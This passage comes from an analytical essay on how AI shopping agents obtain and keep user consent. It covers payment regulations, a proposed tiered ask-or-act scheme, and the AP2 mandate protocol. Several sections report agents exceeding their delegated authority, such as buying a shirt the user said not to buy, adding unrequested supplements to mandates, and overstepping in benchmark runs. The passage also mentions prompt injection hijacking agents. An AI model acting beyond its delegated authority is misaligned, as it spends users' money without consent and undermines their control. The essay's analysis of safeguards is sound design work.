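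An old permission may not reflect what the user would allow now if circumstances have changed. For example, a user may have let an agent buy dog food, but the dog may since have died or been diagnosed with an allergy. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) shows that authority a user properly granted can remain exploitable after the circumstances behind it have changed.

The agent can change too. *Anumati* (2026), a proposed consent protocol for software agents, requires fresh consent when a service publishes a new policy or when a different person becomes the agent's principal. It also notes that after an update, the program that acts may no longer be the one that agreed. Jenkins and colleagues call for research on how oversight duties should change when an agent is updated or connected to new tools. Asking after every update would be tiresome, so a provider could run the new model on each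 user's last 100 purchase decisions and ask only the users for whom its choices differ noticeably.

A permission should also lapse with time, as it can in agency law. An expiry date is easier for software to apply than a "reasonable time". A three-month limit would mean four questions a year, which would take about $2 worth of the user's attention. The question should list what the agent has bought and the total, so that the user knows what they would be agreeing to continue. If the user doesn't reply, the agent could start asking before each order, since stopping entirely might leave the dog without food.

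High confidence in an inferred preference can reduce the agent's need to ask about a moderate cost or a minor change in circumstances, where the main concern is a mistaken purchase. The agent still needs the user's consent to a new kind of act, a new recurring obligation or a conflict of interest, however confident it is.

### How payment rules limit standing authority

Regulators already set limits of this kind for automatic payments. In the US, Regulation E requires consumers to authorize debits that recur at regular intervals in writing, with a signature or an electronic equivalent, according to eCFR's *Preauthorized transfers*. If a payment will vary in amount from the previous one or from the authorized amount, the payee or the bank must give the consumer written notice of the amount and date at least ten days before the payment.

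The payee or bank may let the consumer choose to be notified only when a payment falls outside a specified range, or when it differs from the last one by more than an agreed amount. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1005.10 Preauthorized Transfers* requires the range to be one the consumer could anticipate. For a gas bill, it might run from the lowest summer bill to the highest winter bill.

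A range can catch purchases that a ceiling would miss. Suppose the owner has spent between $42 and $58 a month on dog food over the past year. If the agent adds the $35 supplement to a $45 bag one month, the $80 total is within the owner's ceiling but above the usual range. The test of what a consumer could anticipate would also help decide what counts as a new kind of purchase. An owner who authorizes dog food could anticipate a larger bag, but probably not a supplement.

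Under the commentary, only the consumer may authorize recurring debits, so a merchant can't do it on the consumer's behalf. The CFPB wrote this with merchants in mind, so it doesn't settle whether a shopping agent's electronic signature would count as the consumer's own.

India has stricter rules for most recurring payments by card, prepaid account or UPI (Unified Payments Interface), the country's instant payment network. The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026) requires an extra authentication step when a customer sets up an "e-mandate", a standing permission for recurring payments. Every e-mandate must have a validity period, which the customer can change, and the customer can withdraw the e-mandate at any time. If the amount can vary, the customer must be able to set a maximum for each payment.

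The bank or other issuer must then notify the customer at least 24 hours before each payment, stating the merchant, the amount, the time and the reason. The customer can refuse that payment or cancel the whole e-mandate. The issuer sends another notice after the payment. Payments of up to ₹15,000, roughly $160, can go through without extra authentication. The limit is ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills.

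| | Regulation E | India's e-mandate rules |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the permission | Signed or similarly authenticated writing | Registration with extra authentication |
| Notice before a payment | 10 days, if the amount varies or leaves an agreed range | 24 hours, with exceptions for topping up toll tags and transit cards |
| Fresh approval | Not required when the amount varies | Required above ₹15,000, or ₹100,000 for certain payments |
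| Stopping a payment | Tell the bank at least three business days before | Refuse it after the notice, with extra authentication |
| Expiry date | None required | Required |

Both sets of rules let a payment go ahead if the customer says nothing after a notice. In India, the customer must complete the extra authentication step to refuse, which stops a stranger from cancelling someone's insurance payments but also makes refusing take more effort than staying silent. Another clause lets issuers transfer existing e-mandates to a replacement card. This prevents accidental interruptions, but it also removes an occasion to reconsider the payments, as many American subscribers did when their cards were replaced.

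Neither system would be enough for a shopping agent. Ten days' notice is too long when the bag of dog food is nearly empty, and 24 hours is too short for someone on a long trip. The notices also don't have to list what the customer is buying. If the agent bought $45 of cheese treats instead of $45 of dog food from the same shop, the amount and the merchant would look normal.

India is also preparing rules that would let AI agents make small payments without the user's approval of each one (Reuters, *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments*, 1 September 2026). The plan builds partly on Reserve Pay, which lets customers set aside money for several later payments. Banks cap these amounts at about $105 for up to 90 days, although both limits could change for agents (Apetrei, *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*, 2026). With $105 set aside, the owner's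 agent could buy two $45 bags of dog food but not a third.

According to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026), the network's operator postponed the launch on 9 September while waiting for the central bank's clearance. The remaining work concerns user protection and liability when an agent misbehaves.

### Four levels of permission

An agent can ask about some actions and not others. The following tiers are a proposal that combines the act-or-ask rule, the payment notices and the European Law Institute's distinction between confirming and objecting. No regulator has adopted them in this form.

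| Tier | What the agent does | If the user says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Buys and records the purchase in a log | The earlier permission covers it |
| Act and report | Buys, then immediately explains what it did and how to reverse it | The purchase stands |
| Notify with time to object | Announces the purchase and waits for an agreed period | The agent buys |
| Ask first | Waits for a clear yes | The agent doesn't buy |

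"Act and report" and "notify with time to object" both treat silence as consent, so a user who misses the report or notice pays for the purchase. These tiers are defensible only when the user has already agreed to purchases on that subject and to the procedure, as a book club member does. The user's silence then settles a detail of something they have permitted, but the agent shouldn't treat it as permission for a new subject.

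The agent should also check that the user is reading its notices. If the user leaves three in a row unanswered, for example, the agent could start asking before it acts.

For a permitted purchase, notifying and asking differ only when the user doesn't reply, in which case an agent that notified buys and an agent that asked does not. If p is the probability that the user wants the purchase and h is the harm of an unwanted one, the expected harm of buying is (1 − p)h. The expected loss from not buying is pm, where m is the loss to a user who wanted the purchase. Buying is the better default when (1 − p)h is less than pm, assuming that users who want the purchase are as likely to reply as those who don't. The share of users who reply doesn't affect this comparison, because the default applies only to users who stay silent.

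### Sorting the dog food purchases

An ordinary order of the usual food, placed when the bag runs low, belongs in the first tier. The owner asked for exactly that.

The early order fits "act and report". Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure that the owner would approve, and an unwanted early bag causes $1 of inconvenience. The expected harm is 10 cents, less than the cost of a question. But the agent ordered before the owner's trigger, "when it runs low", so it should tell the owner in case there is no room for a second bag.

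A change of brand normally fits "notify with time to object". Suppose the usual food is out of stock, the agent is 85 percent sure that the owner would accept the replacement, an unwanted bag costs $10 to return, and running out would mean a $15 trip to another shop. If the owner doesn't reply, the expected cost is $1.50 for buying and $12.75 for not buying. The agent should tell the owner a day or two ahead and buy the replacement unless the owner objects. It should ask first if the owner's records show an allergy or if the provider earns more from the new brand.

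The agent needs a clear yes before starting the subscription, because it is a new recurring obligation. The agent could still buy a single bag while it waits for an answer.

The joint supplement also needs a clear yes, because the owner has authorized only dog food. That holds for any estimate of p, though a low one might mean the question isn't worth asking yet. The dog has a vet's appointment on Thursday, so the agent would do better to wait until Friday to ask. Tang and colleagues model this option by treating silence as a chance to learn more and act later.

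The wording of a question affects what a yes permits. "Shall I buy this $35 supplement once?" is easy to answer and leaves little to interpret. Pochampally always replied to the models' questions with "Yes, go ahead with that action." After simple permission questions, the models acted in 117 of 120 cases. A yes doesn't answer "now or on Friday?", so after questions about timing they acted in only a third of cases.

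### Objections to asking again

Each question reduces the time a shopping agent saves, but these tiers would involve fewer questions than OpenAI's current payment screen, which requires approval for every purchase. Suppose an agent makes 20 purchases a month, of which 15 are routine, two are early, two are substitutions and one is new. The user would receive two reports, two notices and one question, instead of 20 requests for approval. The tiers offer a middle option between burdensome manual approvals and automated decisions by a language model. Commercial agents often make users choose between those two, according to a review by Michael and Roesner cited by Salerno and colleagues.

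There is also some evidence that asking prevents unauthorized acts. Pochampally describes AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which agents exceeded their authority. On these tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 10.5 to 26.6 percent of runs, and less often when they had asked the user first. This is only a correlation, and models that ask more may also be more careful in other ways.

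Asking does little good if the user approves the request without reading it, as the evidence on prompt fatigue suggests many would. If a user approves half of all unwanted purchases, asking prevents only half the harm, and the threshold for buying the $35 jar without asking falls from 98.6 to 97.1 percent. Under the act-or-ask rule, the agent should therefore ask slightly less often as the user pays less attention. That may be reasonable for purchases the user has permitted, but a user's carelessness doesn't entitle the agent to accept subscriptions without asking.

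Asking fewer questions would help, and so would making the important ones look different. For a subscription, the user might have to type the monthly price, much as some telemarketing customers must recite part of their account number. Another person could also check the largest payments, which could be worth the trouble for a $3,500 holiday but would be excessive for a $35 jar. In November 2026 India's central bank proposed letting a trusted person authenticate high-value transfers, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026). The draft also included limits that customers set themselves and a switch that blocks outgoing payments.

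Some users will find even these questions paternalistic. As Sunstein argues, forcing people to choose can override their wish to leave a decision to somebody else. Most triggers should therefore be defaults that users can change in advance. Someone who tells the agent to "look after the dog's joints, up to $80 a month" has made supplements a permitted kind of purchase. Users could also set a higher spending threshold, a one-year expiry date, or the terms on which the agent may accept a subscription.

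Users can't waive other people's interests, and they can't meaningfully accept a conflict of interest that the provider hasn't disclosed. A permission with no expiry date is harder to judge. Some people would choose one and be happy with it, but many people keep paying for subscriptions they stopped wanting long ago. Requiring users to answer once a year seems a small imposition, even on those who would rather never be asked.

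A more serious problem is that the provider usually estimates p, h and a. If it values the annoyance of a question at $3 instead of 50 cents, the threshold for the unreturnable jar drops from 98.6 to 91.4 percent. If the agent then makes 100,000 such purchases at 92 percent confidence, and the confidence scores are accurate, users pay $280,000 for jars they don't want. A provider that earns a commission on each jar has a reason to overestimate how annoying questions are.

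Providers can also gain by asking too often. An approval makes it harder for the user to argue later that the agent exceeded its authority, so a provider worried about refunds might request one for everything.

Letting users set the thresholds, as Horvitz did, would reduce both problems, but most people will probably keep the default settings. Regulators could set some of the limits, as the Reserve Bank of India does with its ₹15,000 limit. Where providers set the limits, a test like Regulation E's could stop them from choosing a range so wide that it never triggers a notice. Outside auditors could compare the agent's confidence scores with users' answers to the randomly chosen questions.

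Triggers that don't depend on confidence leave providers less room for self-serving estimates. They are also easier for models to follow, and merchants and banks can enforce some limits without relying on the model. When Pochampally gave three models written rules about when to ask, they were 97.3 to 100 percent accurate, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. The rules were artificial and fairly simple, but an agent instructed to "ask before accepting any subscription" will probably ask, so a provider that leaves out that instruction can't easily blame the model for signing the owner up.

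## How can limits be written so that merchants and banks can check them?

The dog's owner told the agent to spend no more than $80 a month, but the pet shop sees only an order and the bank only a charge. PYMNTS reports that panellists at The Clearing House's annual conference in November 2026 discussed how banks could verify what a shopper has delegated to software. If the shop and the bank could read the owner's limits, they could refuse a purchase that exceeded them, even if the agent had misunderstood its instructions or a criminal had hijacked it.

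The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is a public design for writing limits that merchants and banks can check. It is built around mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user has allowed an agent to buy or pay. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure login.

### How an AP2 purchase works

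AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page or in a message takes control of an agent. It therefore treats every AI model as a possible attacker. It requires ordinary code, not a language model, to run the screen where users approve mandates and the checks that merchants and payment companies perform.

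A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the payment companies. Either can be open, meaning that it sets limits for an order the agent has yet to choose, or closed, meaning that it covers one particular order. A user who is present approves the closed mandates directly. If the user will be away, the purchase works like this:

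1. The agent works out what the user wants and drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate.
2. A trusted screen shows the drafts to the user. Once the user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, the software behind the screen signs them. They contain the agent's public key, so no other program can use them.
3. The agent later finds a product, and the merchant sends it a signed copy of the order.
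4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for that order. Both contain a hash, a short code computed from the order, which would no longer match if someone changed the items or the price.
5. The company that holds the user's card details, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment against the user's limits and releases a token that can pay for the order.
6. The merchant checks the order against the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks the payment mandates again.
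7. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts, which identify the mandates they accepted or give the reason for a refusal.

A merchant that can't tell whether an order fits the limits can return an error that brings the user back to approve the exact order. This lets the merchant require fresh consent even when the agent didn't ask for it.

An open mandate can also expire. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest period that lets the agent complete its task, and the sample mandates in the documentation last one hour. An hour may be long enough to buy concert tickets when they go on sale, but an instruction to "keep ordering dog food" has no point at which the task is complete.

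### The dog food instruction as a mandate

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight kinds of payment limit, and the checkout mandate adds limits on merchants and items. The closest translation of "Keep ordering dog food when it runs low, up to $80 a month" might be:

| Field | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `payment.agent_recurrence` | `MONTHLY`, at most 12 times | One payment a month for a year |
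| `payment.amount_range` | At most 8000 cents | No payment above $80 |
| `payment.allowed_payees` | The usual pet shop | No payments to anyone else |
| `payment.allowed_payment_instruments` | The owner's credit card | No other card or account |
| `payment.reference` | The open checkout mandate | Payment only for orders under that mandate |
| `checkout.allowed_merchants` | The usual pet shop | No orders from other shops |
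| `checkout.line_items` | One bag of the usual food, by product number | No other items |

AP2 also has a `payment.budget` field, but an $80 budget would be wrong here because it is a running total that doesn't reset each month. A $45 bag in January would leave $35, and February's bag would fail the check. A $960 budget for the year, without a limit on each payment, would let the agent spend all of it in a day. Allowing one payment a month, of up to $80, is closer to what the owner said, although it rules out two $40 bags bought a week apart, which the owner's words allow.

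Even the amount can be misread. The specification defines the range in whole cents, but its example gives a maximum of 100.50, presumably in dollars. If the maximum is 8000, a company that reads it as cents would set the ceiling at $80, while one that reads it as dollars would set it at $8,000.

Two parts of the instruction don't fit AP2. It has no standard field for "when it runs low", so the agent alone decides when that is. "Keep" calls for repeat orders. The agent can reuse a payment mandate for these, but it can't spread the items in one checkout mandate over several orders. AP2's designers have left this to a future extension, which would need a way to prevent duplicate orders. Until then, the owner could perhaps approve twelve pairs of mandates at once, each pair valid for one month's payment.

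Under the limits in the table, the checks would treat the agent's four purchases as follows:

| What the agent does | Would the checks stop it? |
|---|---|
| Orders early | Yes, if less than a month has passed since the last payment |
| Switches to another brand | Yes, unless the owner approved that product too |
| Accepts a subscription | Only if the subscription has its own product number |
| Adds the joint supplement | Yes |

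So the checks can stop the early order, the one the owner would probably mind least. They would also stop the agent from replacing a discontinued 12-kilogram bag with an 11.5-kilogram one, because the new bag has a different product number. The owner could avoid some of these refusals by approving a list of acceptable foods in advance.

The supplement would pass the payment checks because it fits within the $80 ceiling. The shop has to reject it because it isn't on the approved list. The payment companies don't normally see that list, so the owner depends on the shop to check it, even though the shop wants to make the sale. But a shop that ignored the list would take a risk, because its own signed order would show an item that the mandate didn't allow.

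The subscription is harder to catch because AP2 has no standard limit on renewal terms. If the shop uses the same product number for a single bag and a monthly delivery, the first order passes. The payment processor has to check that the payment token fits the order, which might block later charges, but the shop could still claim the owner owes the money.

AP2 lets anyone define new limits, so a provider could add one that forbids recurring charges. A company that doesn't recognize a limit must treat the order as failing it. This is safer, but until shops adopted the new limit, even an ordinary bag of food would need the owner's approval. Another new standard, the Legal Context Protocol, records the terms an agent accepts before it buys and blocks higher-risk choices until a person approves them, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026). It could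 protect the owner if renewals count as higher-risk.

### Who decides what goes into the mandate?

The agent drafts the mandates after it "has determined what task the user wishes it to perform", and how it determines the task is "outside of the scope" of AP2. The agent can therefore write an inferred preference into the mandate before any checks take place.

Suppose the agent notices the searches about limping before it drafts the mandate, and lists the joint supplement next to the food. The screen shows the owner a bag, a jar, a shop and an $80 ceiling, and the owner approves them with a fingerprint while making breakfast. The shop and the payment companies will then accept an order for the jar. Because the owner conveyed this approval to the agent, it may well also give the agent actual authority to buy the supplement.

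The signature is good evidence that the owner approved the limits, but it doesn't show that the owner wanted a particular purchase within them. By the time the agent orders the jar, the vet may have prescribed something else. If an agent makes 100 purchases within its limits and the user wants 90 of them, all 100 will have equally good records.

One of AP2's principles is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action". The protocol makes it harder for an agent to act on a new guess at the checkout, because the order has to match limits the user has seen. But the agent can still guess when it writes those limits, and the user has to notice a wrong guess on the approval screen. A provider could make wrong guesses easier to notice by marking which items the user asked for and which the agent suggested.

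AP2's earlier version, 0.1, kept more of this information. Its intent mandate included the user's request in plain words, such as "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", and could require that the purchase be refundable. The fields listed for version 0.2 include neither. Ordinary code can't check whether shoes are cool, but a person settling a dispute could compare the request with what the agent drafted. A refund requirement would have limited the cost of wrong guesses.

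The value of the signature also depends on who signs. In one arrangement, the owner has a digital credential from an organization that merchants and payment companies trust, and can use it to approve mandates for many agents. In the other, the agent's provider shows the approval screen and signs the mandate with its own key. This is simpler and still protects against a thief who steals a mandate. But if the owner complains to the provider that they never approved the supplement, the signature proves only that the provider itself recorded an approval.

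### What the card networks are adding

Mastercard developed a related system, Verifiable Intent, with Google. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reports that it is compatible with AP2 but should also work with other protocols, wallets and payment networks. When the shopper is present, it confirms that they approved the cart and the purchase. When the agent shops alone, it gives the merchant enough information to judge whether to ask for another confirmation. Merchants have to weigh the chance that asking will lose the sale against the chance that a wrong order will lead to a chargeback.

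According to Goodwin, Visa's rules require an agent's provider to register with the network, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. A provider that follows the rules will probably avoid network fines, but its users can still sue it for breach of contract or for exceeding the authority they gave it.

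Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payments company Ant International on a "Know-Your-Agent" framework, which they launched in September 2026. Card networks and digital wallets would use common standards to recognize trusted agents while keeping their own risk controls, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). This would help a shop tell a registered agent from a criminal's program, but it would not show whether the owner had allowed the agent to buy a joint supplement, since even a trusted agent can make a bad guess.

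### Keeping a running total

Some limits are difficult to check one purchase at a time. Suppose the owner lets the agent use two shops but spend no more than $80 a month in total. The agent buys a $45 bag from the first shop and, two weeks later, a $50 bag from the second. Each order is below $80, but together they come to $95. A digital wallet that handled both payments could add them up. If the agent used a different payment company for each order, neither company would know the total.

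AP2 requires companies to track earlier payments when they check a budget or a recurrence limit, but it doesn't give them a shared place to do so. Farigate, which makes software for checking mandates, records both limits as evidence but doesn't yet enforce them across purchases.

On 1 September 2026, EMVCo, the technical body that manages the specifications behind chip cards, proposed a draft framework for "Intent Services", a shared layer where payment companies could register what a consumer has authorized, look it up and update it before, during and after a purchase. EMVCo (2026) says this would complement systems such as Verifiable Intent by covering recurring purchases, cumulative budgets and what happens after a sale. In the two-shop example, the shared record would show $35 left after the first bag, so the second order would fail.

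The proposal is at an early stage. EMVCo took public comments until 30 September and may later add ways to identify agents and mark payments involving them. No company has to adopt Intent Services, as PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* points out. According to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*, the draft doesn't change subscription law, but it raises the question of what will count as proof that a customer authorized a recurring purchase. For example, a record that allows one bag of food a month would be poor evidence that the owner had agreed to a subscription.

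Many shoppers may want more control before they let an agent pay for them. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports a survey in which 56 percent of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37 percent would let it authorize payments.

### Cancelling a mandate everywhere

Merchants could also check a shared record to see whether a user has withdrawn permission. AP2 advises providers to let users manage their active mandates, to keep mandates short and to notify users even when the agent acts alone. However, it doesn't define a message for notifying merchants and payment companies that a user has cancelled an open mandate. If a faulty agent places an order after the user cancels, the signature is still genuine and the mandate may not have expired, so the order can pass every check.

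A short expiry period reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. If the owner cancels at a random time, a twelve-month mandate will have six months left on average, and a one-month mandate about two weeks. But the owner would have to approve a one-month mandate twelve times a year. With a shared record, the owner could approve a longer mandate and cancel it once, and every company that looked it up would see the cancellation. A shop that could have checked the record would also find it harder to argue that it reasonably believed the agent still had authority.

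This works only if companies check the record at the time of each purchase. They would also need a rule for when the service is down. Accepting orders during an outage would let a cancelled mandate work again for a few hours, but refusing them would delay some valid orders, such as dog food. For small, returnable purchases, accepting the order is probably better, as long as someone other than the user pays for mistakes.

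### What the records reveal

AP2 is designed to show each company as little as possible. The merchant sees the order but doesn't need to see the user's payment limits, and the payment companies see the amount but don't need to see the items. If the user approved five foods, the agent can reveal only the one it is buying and hide the other four. If there is a dispute, the hash lets someone match the order record to the payment record.

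These protections can fail when one company plays several roles. A shop that processes its own payments could learn from the payment mandate that the owner is willing to pay up to $80, which would give it a reason to charge more than $45 for the bag. Companies can also agree to share mandates outside the protocol.

A shared service creates a larger privacy risk because it could hold permissions that one person has given to many agents for use at many shops. A list of approved products might reveal an illness, a religion or a pregnancy, even if the person never bought any of the products. The service could reduce this risk by storing only what each check needs. To enforce an $80 limit, it needs to store the amount left and whether the mandate is still valid, but not that the person bought dog food.

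Whoever checks a limit across several purchases has to recognize the same mandate each time. In Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, warns that even a random identifier can link a person's activity across services. Luitel recommends making such identifiers short-lived and visible only to the companies taking part in the task. This is easy enough for a single purchase, but a yearly budget needs an identifier, or a chain of linked ones, that lasts the whole year. Anyone who wants a long-running limit across several shops therefore has to accept some tracking. The agent's owner could avoid most of it by using one shop and one card.

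### Does a record help after an unwanted purchase?

Luitel's main criticism is that good records don't settle who should pay. In the article's example, a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task.

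Luitel proposes giving each task a reference that accompanies every request, along with a signed rule that the retailer checks before selling. The user would get a plain-language receipt explaining what the agent tried to do and why the retailer refused. AP2 meets some of these requirements, in Luitel's view, but it doesn't specify who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it.

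*Fortune* republished the article as *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), with a headline adding that this is "no help when it buys something you didn't approve". That criticism is too harsh in the case of the shirt, because the user would never have signed an AP2 mandate to buy it, so a retailer that followed the protocol would have refused the order. It is fairer for a joint supplement that the agent added to a mandate unnoticed, because every check would pass and AP2 offers the owner no refund.

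AP2's designers answer that the protocol is meant to supply evidence, which card networks can use to set their own liability rules. In a dispute, the network could compare the mandate with the order. They also argue that limits contain the damage even when an agent chooses badly or an attacker misleads it. Both answers are reasonable, because a payment protocol can't change consumer law in every country, and an owner whose agent can spend at most $80 a month is much safer than one whose agent has a card with no limit.

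But who benefits from better evidence depends on what the mandate lists. A mandate that lists only dog food helps the owner get the money back for the supplement. If it also lists the supplement, the shop has proof of authorization that it would otherwise struggle to produce in a chargeback, and an owner who might have won without AP2 will probably lose. The records will therefore favor the merchant more often as agents draft broader mandates.

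The most useful evidence in such a case would be the reason the agent put the supplement on the list. *Chargebacks in agentic commerce*, a guide from the payments company Checkout.com, says merchants will need to show how an agent derived the items, quantities or preferences. Only the provider has access to that information, and unless a law or contract requires it, the provider has little reason to keep a log showing that its agent turned a web search into a $35 purchase.

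The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would provide part of what merchants and banks need to check limits. As Luitel describes it, agents that act for users would generally have to keep real-time records of their actions, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would identify or develop standards for verifying what users had delegated. The bill doesn't expressly require records that link the user's instruction to the retailer's order and the final charge. NIST's work on agent identity will begin with agents that operate inside organizations, and leaves shopping agents that deal with outside companies for later.

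A refund also requires someone who has agreed to pay it. American Express has promised to do so for registered agents, which suggests that purchase records can support a remedy when a company chooses to offer one. Elsewhere, liability is "being negotiated company to company", according to a person quoted in Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming* (2026), and users usually aren't part of those negotiations. *ADRP* (2026), a draft protocol for disputes over agents' work, would let an arbitrator sign a ruling that overrides the original record of what an agent delivered. Its first version covers only dealings between US businesses, so the dog's owner couldn't use it.
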